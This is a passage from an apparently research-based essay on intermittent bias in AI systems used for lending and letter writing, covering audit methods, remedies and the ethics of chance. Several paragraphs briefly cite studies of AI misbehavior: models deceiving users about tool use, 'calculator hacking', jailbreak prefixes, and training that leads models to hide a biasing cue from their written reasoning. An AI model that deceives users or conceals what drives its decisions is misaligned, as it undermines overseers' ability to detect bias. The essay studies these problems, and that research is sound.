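Rare outputs can also come from rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often random inputs make a model produce a particular token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extending it beyond the observed range also beat plain sampling. The models had at most four layers, so these results are weak evidence about commercial systems.

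A third approach forecasts the worst requests from less extreme ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores tend to rise by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

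For example, suppose that among 1,000 requests for letters, the tenth-worst request leads the model to produce a stereotype 1% of the time, and the worst does so 3% of the time. Extending the line through these two points gives about 7% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on choices such as seeking power, not on bias. When they used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast for the chemical and biological requests was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but too rough to compare two groups whose rates differ by a factor of two. The method also relies on future requests resembling the tested ones, and it needs many draws per request. With 100 draws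 each, most requests that produce a stereotype 0.1% of the time would show none.

### What a certificate of low bias covers

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, offer a statistical guarantee that needs no access to the model's internals. Their method, LLMCert-B, works on a pair of prompts that differ only in gender or race:

1. It generates a random prefix and puts it in front of both prompts.
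2. The model answers both, and a bias detector compares the answers.
3. After 50 prefixes, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased pair of answers.

The prefixes were either random tokens or variations on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On 250 pairs about men and women in various professions, random tokens had little effect, and the lower end of the average interval was 0.92 or 0.93 for each of nine models. With mixtures of jailbreaks, the average interval fell to 0.22–0.42 for Mistral 7B and 0.44–0.67 for GPT-3.5, but stayed at 0.92–1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old.

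With 50 samples, the lower limit is only 0.93 even when no pair is biased. The best certificates are therefore compatible with bias in 7% of pairs, far above the rates in the letter example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 prefixes with no biased pairs.

The guarantee covers only the chosen prefixes and what the detector counts as bias. The detector for the gender prompts matched human judgements in 76% of cases. A refusal to answer counts as unbiased, and the method has no baseline for how often two answers to the same prompt would differ. A lender could learn more from the method by replacing the jailbreaks with a random sample of its own applications.

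### Searching for biases nobody has listed

An auditor who looks only for gender and race stereotypes may miss a system that penalizes informal writing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such overlooked factors. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might influence the decision. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that removes it. The method then compares the audited model's decisions on the two versions using McNemar's test, with a strict correction for the number of attributes. It keeps an attribute only if the audited model cited it in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decisions differed.

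The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 percentage points more often when the application indicated good English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal. Every unstated gender gap favored women, and every unstated racial gap favored minorities. To check their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize certain attributes. The method detected 34 of these 40 biases.

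Strict tests tend to exaggerate the gaps that pass them, since a small gap passes only when chance makes it look larger. This applies to the gaps reported by Arcuschin and colleagues, who describe them as lower bounds because strict tests screen out borderline cases. About a third of the reported gaps also have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The reported gaps are best treated as leads for an audit with fresh data.

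The method collects one answer per version, which is enough to find an average gap but not a rare stereotype. For open-ended answers, the researchers suggest replacing the decision with another measurement, such as a toxicity score. Such an audit would still need the sample sizes above. The method also can't find an attribute that the language model doesn't generate.

### Why targeted searches cannot give a rate

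In red-teaming, testers write prompts designed to provoke bad answers. If 40 of 500 such prompts produce a stereotype, the 8% rate doesn't measure how often stereotypes appear in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that a targeted search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. The results also depend on the source of the prompts. Zollo and colleagues found that using a different model to generate the attacks changed which chatbot looked fairest.

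Importance sampling is also a targeted search, but the auditor records how much more likely it made each answer and can therefore correct the estimated rate. Auditors without access to the model's internals can do something similar by sampling a type of request separately and weighting its rate by its share of all requests. Suppose red-teaming suggests that the stereotype appears mainly in letters for engineers, which make up 5% of requests. The auditor draws 1,000 of these letters and finds the stereotype in 20, a rate of 2%. These letters contribute 5% × 2% = 0.1% to the overall rate. The auditor still has to sample the other 95% of requests, because even 1,000 letters without the stereotype there would not rule out a rate of 0.3%.

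Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, track the probability of rare outputs in another way. They score the answers to random prompts for severity, keep a fixed share of the prompts with the worst answers, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach behavior with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. They tested this on excessively long and repetitive answers. Testing for bias this way would need a graded score instead of a yes-or-no judgement. The rate applies to their artificial prompts, and they warn against treating it as an estimate for real use.

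### Estimating rates from real conversations

If the goal is to estimate how often a model gives biased outputs in real use, the best prompts are those that users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses such prompts before releasing a model. The company takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write the next answer, and grades the results. After the release, it applies the same grader to real traffic and compares the rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests.

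The study covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in only 7 of 13, which is good evidence that targeted prompts predict rates poorly.

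The simulation can still be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of a behavior called calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but both rates count whatever the grader flags, so both could be too high.

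Monitoring after release covers far more answers than any audit. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as an early warning. But real requests don't come in counterfactual pairs, so if women receive more letters that praise their warmth, it may be because they asked for different letters or described themselves differently. To test whether the name itself makes a difference, the developer can replay a sample of the requests with only the name changed, as Eloundou and colleagues did. Because the rest of the wording stays the same, this test will miss bias against a group's style of writing.

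Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were weaker but still informative. A lender's auditor would do better to ask for a random sample of the lender's requests, since few people discuss loan files in public chats.

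## Reducing intermittent unfairness

The right remedy depends on what the audit found. If the lender's system approves an application 60% of the time under name A and 52% under name B, the lender has to stop the name from affecting the probability of approval. If the system approves the application 56% of the time under either name, the lender has to make decisions depend less on chance. If one letter in a thousand contains a demeaning stereotype, the lender has to catch that letter before it goes out. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

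### Voting over several draws

The lender can draw five assessments of each application and follow the majority. If a single draw approves with probability *p*, the vote approves with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals. For name A they are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68.3%. For name B the total is 53.7%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 14.5.

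| Draws per decision | Approval under A | Approval under B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| 5 | 68% | 54% | 14.5 points |
| 25 | 85% | 58% | 27 points |
| 101 | 98% | 66% | 32 points |
| 1,001 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

A majority vote over five draws hardly stabilizes B's decision either. Two such votes would disagree 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.9% for two single draws. As more draws are added to the vote, the gap eventually closes because both probabilities are above half. If the probabilities were 55% and 45%, the gap would keep growing toward 100 points.

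Voting has the opposite effect on low rates. If A's approval rate is 10% and B's is 5%, voting lowers them to about 0.9% and 0.1%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to less than 1. But A goes from being twice as likely as B to get the loan to about seven times as likely. An audit that reports only the difference in points would show this as an improvement.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of voting by dividing ten runs of their clinical agent into separate groups and comparing the groups' majority decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5's self-disagreement fell from 8.7% with single draws to 6.3% with votes of three and 5.3% with votes of five, the last a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). On the four models they ran locally, votes of five reduced self-disagreement by between 8% and 47%. Voting works quickly when a system already leans strongly one way, but more slowly when its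 decisions are close to evenly split, and not at all when the split is exactly even. Of Haiku's 21 unstable combinations of patient and decision, 11 had a "yes" rate between 30% and 70%.

Voting can make decisions more stable but less accurate, because it favors the more common answer even when that answer is wrong. If a system makes the right yes-or-no decision 40% of the time, a majority vote over five runs is right only 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

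Voting also cannot remove a bias that most of the sampled outputs share. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model judge whether online comments were toxic, using either one chain of reasoning or a majority vote over 32. For comments that mentioned Christians or Muslims, the gap in error rates exceeded 60 percentage points with either method and was slightly larger with the vote.

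The researchers then gave fairer reasoning more weight in the vote. A second model scored each step of a chain for fairness, and the chain's weight was proportional to exp(average score / 0.2). In a test on predicting reoffending, a chain that relied on the defendant's record scored 0.93 and one that cited statistics about Black men scored 0.70, so the first counted about three times as much. This weighting cut the religious gap by more than ten points without reducing accuracy. Hall and colleagues expect the scorer to miss subtler bias that shows up only in statistics, because it was trained on examples of explicit stereotyping.

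### Running the system at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most chance variation and takes less compute than voting. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their test five times at this setting on four local models. Three gave consistent results every time, and the fourth, Phi-3 Mini, had its rate of inconsistent results fall from 23.8% to 2.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accessed through a hosted service, still gave inconsistent results in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3%, down from about 10% at temperature 1. The service returned 48 different "system fingerprints" over 400 calls, which suggests that its set-up kept changing.

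Setting the temperature to 0 can make a model reject the same people every time. Suppose a model approves an application 55% of the time under name A and 45% of the time under name B. If those rates become 100% and 0% at temperature 0, an applicant under name B loses the reasonable chance of success that a second try used to offer. Some philosophers defend deliberate lotteries for close cases partly for this reason.

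### Removing cues from the input

Withholding the name from the model is the simplest remedy for a name effect. The gap between the two versions of the loan file would disappear because the files would be identical. Real applicants, however, differ in more than their names. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college affiliation to anonymized résumés. The models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

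Writing style is harder to remove than a name. Priest tried to remove it from 500 consumer complaints, each written in 36 styles, by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version in one plain, neutral, polite style before the decision. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (money), GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002, and its status gap fell 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. The gaps in who received money shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A repeat with fresh decisions on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

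The same rewriting reversed two gaps in the decision model Jev. Before rewriting, Jev favored older writers by 0.015 and college-educated writers by 0.008. Afterwards, it favored younger writers by 0.012 and less educated writers by 0.007.

Individual decisions did not clearly become more stable. The average difference between two versions of a complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which is compatible with no change, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. Priest suggests this is because a standardized text is just another wording, and the decision still depends on wording.

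Averaging the outcomes of three rewrites (plain, formal and simple) did better. Compared with the original texts, this instability fell by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev, and Jev's gaps came within 0.001 of zero. Part of the gain is arithmetic, since an average of three decisions varies less than one decision. Each complainant also receives a single remedy rather than an average. When a majority vote across the three rewrites decided whether to award money, the share of version pairs with different results fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, and the change for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. Three rewrites also cost three times as much as one.

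Rewriting can change the facts as well. At least one of two AI checkers flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardized texts. The rewrites also made complaints sound less emotional, and distress can show that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends using the standardized text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

### Asking the model to be fair

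Adding an instruction such as "do not let race influence this decision" is easy, but its effect is hard to predict. Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested several such prompts in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. Two of them increased racial bias in simulated university admissions by 45% and 70%, and in simulated hiring by 137% and 141%. Other prompts led the model to reject every job applicant, which closes the racial gap without helping any applicant.

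Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions worked in simple hiring tests but failed once the prompt resembled a real one. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to explain their reasoning first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favored Black and female candidates. A lender that tests a fairness prompt on files without realistic context could therefore wrongly conclude that the prompt works.

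Other tests are also discouraging. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* found that fairness instructions made the graders only modestly more consistent. Hall and colleagues found that a fairness prompt narrowed some gaps but substantially reduced accuracy.

### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text:

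1. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.
2. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.
3. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to that midpoint at every layer, so that it processed every candidate as neither Black nor White, and neither male nor female.

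The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, including when the college was the only clue to race. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders. The tests also measured only average gaps, so they don't show whether individual decisions became more stable or whether effects that cancel out across cases remained.

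### Training the model to treat both versions alike

*Consistency training* teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. A common method is to take the model's answer to a prompt without the cue and train it to give that answer when the cue is present. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that this training made models less likely to mention the cue in their reasoning when it still changed their answer. Someone checking the reasoning would be more likely to miss the bias.

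Their alternative compares rates instead of whole answers. Applied to the loan example with version A as the reference, it would draw many decisions on each version and reward each decision on B by

−(*p*_B − *p*_A) × (*T* − *p*_B)

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the observed approval rates and *T* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With rates of 60% and 52%, an approval of B earns 0.08 × 0.48 = 0.038 and a refusal earns 0.08 × (−0.52) = −0.042. Training therefore makes approvals of B more likely until the two rates match, and then the reward is zero. If A's rate stays at 60%, the system ends up approving both versions 60% of the time, and two draws still disagree 48% of the time. The method targets the gap and leaves the randomness alone.

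Imran and colleagues tested this method on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an answer the user seems to prefer. For kinds of cue absent from the training data, it matched the common method on one model and did better on the other. It mostly preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, though one model mentioned the cue used in training less often.

A lender would face a harder problem because the gap between its two loan approval rates is small. With 128 answers per version, the number the researchers drew, the measured gap has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the reward would push the model in the wrong direction on about one application in ten.

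There is little evidence yet on whether consistency training reduces demographic bias. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier experiments covered only sycophancy and jailbreaks. Two other papers describe side effects. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models learn to ignore cues without learning which ones matter, a risk in medicine, where a patient's sex is sometimes relevant. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows that the training can worsen faults the model already has. This is plausible because the model is trained to match its own earlier answers. Training may also help only at the settings the developer tested, as happened with the diffusion language models.

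### Filtering out rare biased content

A filter works well for content that is rare and easy to recognize. A second model reads each letter before it goes out, and if it flags the letter, the system generates another. A filter with the earlier grader's error rates (it flags 90% of stereotyped letters and 1% of harmless ones) would cut the share of stereotyped letters from 0.1% to about 0.01%, and the system would regenerate only about one letter in a hundred. False alarms would ruin an estimate of the rate, but they do little harm here because the system only has to generate another letter.

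The same filter works badly when a request produces the stereotype in nearly every draw. If 95% of the letters for one request contain the stereotype, 66% of the letters that pass the filter still do, and the system needs about seven draws to produce one that passes. The lender should limit the number of retries and have a person write the letter when the limit is reached.

False alarms can also remove harmless content about particular groups. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training examples for Hall and colleagues, sometimes marked a sentence as biased only because it named a group. Suppose half of the harmless letters about an engineer mention that she founded a network for women in engineering, and a filter wrongly flags 20% of those letters and none of the others. The share of harmless letters mentioning the network would then fall from 50% to 44% after filtering.

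A filter can't close the gap in loan decisions, because a single refusal contains nothing to flag. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the bias either. In a test with a gap of 10 to 11 points, Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either attribute.

### Sending split decisions to a person

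When repeated draws disagree, the system can refer the decision to a person. If the clinical agent had referred every decision on which Haiku's ten runs split, clinicians would have received 21 of the 96. In the loan example, five draws split 91% of the time under name A and 94% under name B, so loan officers would decide almost every case themselves.

Referral rates can also differ between groups. Suppose the system approves an application 10% of the time under name A and 2% under name B, and refers it to a human reviewer whenever five draws disagree. It would refer the application 41% of the time under A and 10% under B, and refuse nearly all the rest without human review. The applicant with the worse odds would therefore also be less likely to reach someone who could correct the error.

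Priest simulated referring the 20% of complaints on which Jev was least certain and detected no difference between writing styles, but this does not establish that there was none. Priest also cites 2021 research by Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, which found that abstaining on uncertain cases can magnify disparities between groups.

Human reviewers may discriminate too, as the original correspondence audits showed. The lender should hide the applicant's name from them where possible and measure the gap in final decisions, after review.

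### Choosing a remedy and auditing again

| What the audit found | What to try first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The name shifts most cases in the same direction | Remove the name and other cues, or edit the activations | Other details reveal the group, or the gap reverses |
| The name shifts cases in opposite directions | The same remedies, judged by the average of δ² | The average gap was already near zero, so it can't show an improvement |
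| Decisions are unstable but lean clearly one way, with no group gap | Vote over several draws | The vote makes a common mistake more common |
| Decisions are unstable and close to an even split | Write clearer criteria, then refer split decisions to a person | Reviewers are overloaded, or one group gets fewer reviews |
| Decisions are unstable and there is a group gap | Reduce the gap before voting or lowering the temperature | Either step enlarges what remains of the gap |
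| Biased content appears in a few draws | Filter and redraw | The filter removes harmless mentions of a group |
| Biased content appears in nearly every draw | Change the prompt or the model | A filter runs through many draws and still lets the content through |

Adding a remedy makes the system a new one, so the lender has to audit it again. Priest recommends using the same design as in the first audit, and Jev's reversed gaps show why. The second audit should report both the signed gap and self-disagreement, even if the remedy was meant for only one of them.

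A test of a remedy should use fresh applications and run the old and new systems on them side by side, in random order. Lenders usually introduce a remedy after an audit finds a large gap, and chance may have made that gap look larger than it was. A second audit would then tend to find a smaller gap even if the remedy did nothing.

Confirming an improvement takes more data than finding the problem. The lender would need about 600 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point loan gap. It would need about 4,800 for the same chance of confirming that a remedy had halved the gap, with each application run once under each name on both the original and remedied systems.

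## Whether occasional unfairness is a different wrong

A lender that lowers its system's temperature to 0 can turn occasional unfairness into permanent unfairness. For example, approval rates of 55% under name A and 45% under name B can become 100% and 0%. Most people would say the lender has made things worse, but they might give different reasons. Some would point to the extra loans that people under name B lose. Others would object to the unequal chances, regardless of who gets a loan. Still others would say the old system already wronged applicants under both names, because such an important decision shouldn't depend on chance.

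### Counting only the expected harm

Suppose one chatbot has a 2% chance of showing bias against each of a million people, and another always shows bias against the same 20,000 of them and no one else. If the outcomes are independent, the first chatbot will almost certainly mistreat between 19,500 and 20,500 people. Someone who cares only about the expected number of victims will see no difference. This view has some appeal. A person who loses a job over a biased reference letter isn't comforted to hear that 98% of letters were fine, and a developer who can predict the number of victims this closely can't dismiss the 2% as bad luck.

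The two chatbots are equivalent only if everyone uses them once. If everyone uses them ten times, each chatbot gives about 200,000 biased answers. The first spreads them over roughly 183,000 people, fewer than 1,000 of whom get three or more. The second gives ten to each of the same 20,000 people. Ten refusals in a row probably do a person more than ten times the harm of one, because someone with a single refusal can usually try elsewhere. A careful estimate of expected harm would include this difference, and would therefore be higher for systematic bias.

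Such a count usually leaves out people who faced worse odds but weren't harmed, such as the applicants under name B who got their loans, though it could include them. *The moral importance of selecting people randomly* (2008) judges actions purely by their outcomes, yet still recommends distributing vaccine by lottery, because even an unrealized chance matters morally.

### Unequal chances before and after the draw

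If the wrong is giving applicants unequal chances, every applicant with name B in the original loan example has a complaint, including the 52% whom the system approves. On this view, intermittent and systematic bias are the same wrong in different amounts, and that wrong is absent when a system approves both names 56% of the time.

A lender might reply that nobody chooses their name, so everyone had the same chance of getting the worse odds. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, considers a similar defense of a school that always gives its last place to a white child over an equally qualified black child. If each child had an equal chance of being born white, the policy might look like a fair lottery. Saunders answers that no such lottery took place. The children are already particular people, and the policy gives the black child no chance.

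A harder question is whether to judge a risky policy by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them. Philosophers have debated this mostly within contractualism, the family of theories that test a policy by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject it. *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyzes one of each child's legs. Another paralyzes no one but leaves each child with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick defends the second because it offers every child the better prospect. Critics who judge by the outcome reply that about 1,000 children will die, and that those children have a far stronger complaint than children with a paralyzed leg.

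In another version of the case, genes already determine which children will die if given the second vaccine, but there is no time to test for them. Frick sees no important difference, since a child's chances look the same either way. Spiekermann disagrees, arguing that whoever runs a lottery owes the losers a reason to accept the result. A good reason requires both that the probabilities were fair and that the loser could easily have won. The second condition isn't met for children with the fatal genes.

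This test distinguishes the loan systems quite well. An applicant refused under name B at 52% could easily have got the loan, but the probabilities weren't fair. If the system always refuses B, the applicant could not easily have got the loan, and the probabilities were also unfair. Victims of intermittent bias therefore have one complaint fewer than victims of systematic bias, but they can still complain of discrimination.

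Looking only at prospects also has a drawback. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it can't explain why people should be compensated when a risky practice eventually harms them. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm that occurs and the risk people live under. That seems right for the loan case, because every applicant under name B faced worse odds, and those the system refused also went without the money.

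### Arbitrary decisions that favor no group

If the system approves both names 56% of the time, the applicants it refuses can't complain of discrimination. They can still complain that a random number settled their application. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision does not, in itself, wrong anyone. They go through what "arbitrary" could mean:

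1. It could mean unpredictable. Applicants may be entitled to a predictable decision if the lender announced its criteria, but then the wrong lies in the lender's going back on its word.
2. It could mean that no rule constrains the decision. But an algorithm is a set of rules. Applicants may have a right to an explanation, but its purpose is to expose illegal criteria, correct false data and help people qualify next time.
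3. It could mean unreasonable, which Creel and Hellman consider the most plausible reading. An unreasonable method serves the lender's own aims badly, for instance by turning away people who would repay. That is a pity, but a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently.
4. It could mean failing to treat like cases alike. But people are alike only with respect to some purpose. If the purpose is to find people who will repay, treating two equally good borrowers differently is the same failure as in step 3.

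On this account, refusing someone for their race wrongs them because the reason is bad, not because it is arbitrary.

Creel and Hellman mostly have in mind algorithms that give the same answer to the same input. They add that an algorithm with randomness is still reproducible at a higher level of abstraction. By that standard, a system that approves a file with a probability of 56% would count as following a rule, but this is a weak form of consistency because two people with identical files could get different decisions.

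Sampled decisions are more vulnerable at step 1. A lender that asks for payslips and a repayment history implies that these will decide the application. If chance decides borderline applications and the lender hasn't disclosed this, it has misled its applicants. Creel and Hellman's exception would therefore cover many lenders that use such a system.

Their argument is also limited to fields such as hiring and lending, where no outside standard dictates the criteria, and they accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. A patient in severe pain has a claim to treatment that fits her condition, regardless of who else needs care. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) similarly argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that randomizing criminal verdicts would be unfair, because a court has to judge each defendant separately. In medicine and the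 courts, an arbitrary decision can wrong someone even when no group is worse off.

### One rule everywhere, or a fresh draw each time

For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem begins when many institutions apply the same rule. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a hiring model's training data all happened to be poor employees, so the model learns to reject anyone who went there. Those graduates can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but they are shut out of work if nearly every employer does. Excluding people from work requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. An accurate rule has some justification, but even that may not be enough. Priest cites Creel and Hellman for the view that arbitrariness at scale has moral weight of its own, but they claim that the exclusion does the harm and that arbitrariness matters only because it leaves the exclusion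 unjustified.

Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools. Using different vendors may not help much if those vendors train their models on the same data.

Creel and Hellman therefore want to reduce the repetition rather than the arbitrariness. They suggest keeping several models that are about equally accurate and picking one at random for each decision. A qualified candidate whom one model wrongly rejects would then pass at some employers.

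Sampling from a language model can have a similar effect by accident. If ten lenders use one fixed model, anyone it refuses will be refused by all ten. If they use a system that makes a fresh draw each time and approves a given applicant 56% of the time, only about one such applicant in 3,700 will be refused by all ten. Fresh draws also reduce exclusion when the system is biased, but not equally for everyone.

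| Lenders tried | All refuse under A (60% approval) | All refuse under B (52% approval) | B's risk compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 6.4% | 11.1% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 6.2 times |

Total exclusion becomes rare for both names, but what remains of it falls more and more heavily on B.

Fresh draws also do little for someone whose chance is close to zero. An applicant whom the system approves 2% of the time still has about an 82% chance of ten refusals in ten attempts. Fresh draws don't help where there is only one attempt, as in an emergency room, or where an early refusal damages later applications. The case for sampling as a remedy for exclusion is therefore strongest for borderline applicants who can keep trying without penalty.

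### What makes a lottery fair

Some philosophers think fairness can require chance. *Selecting people randomly* (Broome, 1984) argues that a utilitarian approach can't adequately explain when it does. Broome went on to develop a theory that, as Jain and colleagues describe it, rests on *claims*, the reasons why a person is owed a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. If one patient's claim is slightly stronger, that patient should get a slightly better chance.

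Fairness in Broome's sense is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims can receive nothing and still be treated with perfect fairness. A loan system that refuses everyone would therefore count as fair, so a lender needs reasons other than fairness to approve anyone.

Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if someone with a far weaker claim won. To address this, Jain and colleagues suggest giving part of the supply to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss unemployment data, with a model choosing a quarter of the people for help. When the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of the people chosen did stay out of work for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places lowered that figure by less than a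 percentage point. In a separate simulation, when there were at least three institutions, giving up 2% of the expected benefit cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

A sampled loan decision looks a little like Broome's weighted lottery, since better files generally get better odds. It differs in ways that matter.

Lotteries are for allocating goods that are too scarce for everyone to have. A lender with enough money for every sound applicant has no need to reject some at random. Even when loans are scarce, each applicant's chance has to match the strength of their claim to a loan, and a model's approval probability doesn't measure that. A different temperature setting would change the probability even if nothing about the applicant had changed. The same file also gets different odds under a different name, although the applicant's claim is the same.

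Saunders is more permissive about how a lottery works, and holds that even a biased coin can settle a dispute fairly if nobody knows which way it is biased. But this defense no longer applies once an audit has found the 8-point gap, because the lender then knows whom the system favors.

The other difference is that a real lottery is disclosed. It can show people that the organizer took their claims seriously and couldn't satisfy them all, but not if the organizer tells them it judged their applications on the merits. A lender that wants a real lottery could approve the applicants who succeed in every draw, then hold a public lottery among those with mixed results. It should give them equal chances, because weighting their chances by their share of approvals would carry the gap between A and B into the lottery.

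### Noise in human judgement

People are inconsistent too. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should agree. At one insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%, though executives had expected about 10%. The book treats noise as error. If a premium is too high for one customer and too low for another, the company has made two mistakes, even if the average is right.

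A lender has less excuse for leaving random variation in an AI system's decisions than in its loan officers' decisions, because it can measure the system's variation by running the same file through the model a hundred times. The same test would not work on a loan officer, who would remember the file. If someone compares the system with an ideal judge, the lender can fairly reply that its loan officers are no more consistent, which may well be true.

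Jain and colleagues don't accept human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery. Judges disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, but nothing ensures that the resulting chances match people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalized groups. The same objection applies to the randomness in how an AI system samples its outputs.

*Noise* and the case for lotteries conflict less than they seem to. If there is a correct insurance premium, variation around it is a mistake. But when two people have equal claims to one kidney, there is no correct recipient, and consistency would only mean that the same kind of person always gets it. Loans fall in between, because an applicant either will or won't repay, but nobody can know which in advance.

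### Harder to notice, prove or anticipate

Intermittent bias is arguably worse than its size suggests, because its victims are less likely to notice it when the system approves many people like them. Even an auditor needs hundreds of draws to find the 8-point gap on a single file. But an applicant who sees only her own refusal can't detect systematic bias either. The lender can detect both, so the difficulty of noticing intermittent bias is mainly a reason to require the lender to check for it.

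Occasional unfairness is also harder to prove, because a refused applicant won't learn whether her name mattered even if she gets the lender to run her file again. This adds to the injury but doesn't change what the lender did to her, and the law can respond by changing who has to prove what.

Unpredictable treatment may also be harder to bear. Matta, Scott and colleagues (2017), in *Is Consistently Unfair Better Than Sporadically Fair?*, randomly assigned 202 students to a supervisor who was always fair, always unfair, or fair only some of the time. The students estimated share prices while the researchers monitored their heart rates. Those with the inconsistent supervisor showed more physiological stress than the other two groups. A second study also linked variable treatment with stress among employees.

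These results concern how respectfully a supervisor treats someone day after day, but a loan applicant may deal with the system once and never learn that it is erratic. The findings probably apply better to workers whom an AI system grades every week, such as the call-centre staff in the earlier audit. Even for those workers, the finding that erratic treatment is more stressful doesn't make consistent unfairness any less unfair.

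### The advantage of knowing to retry

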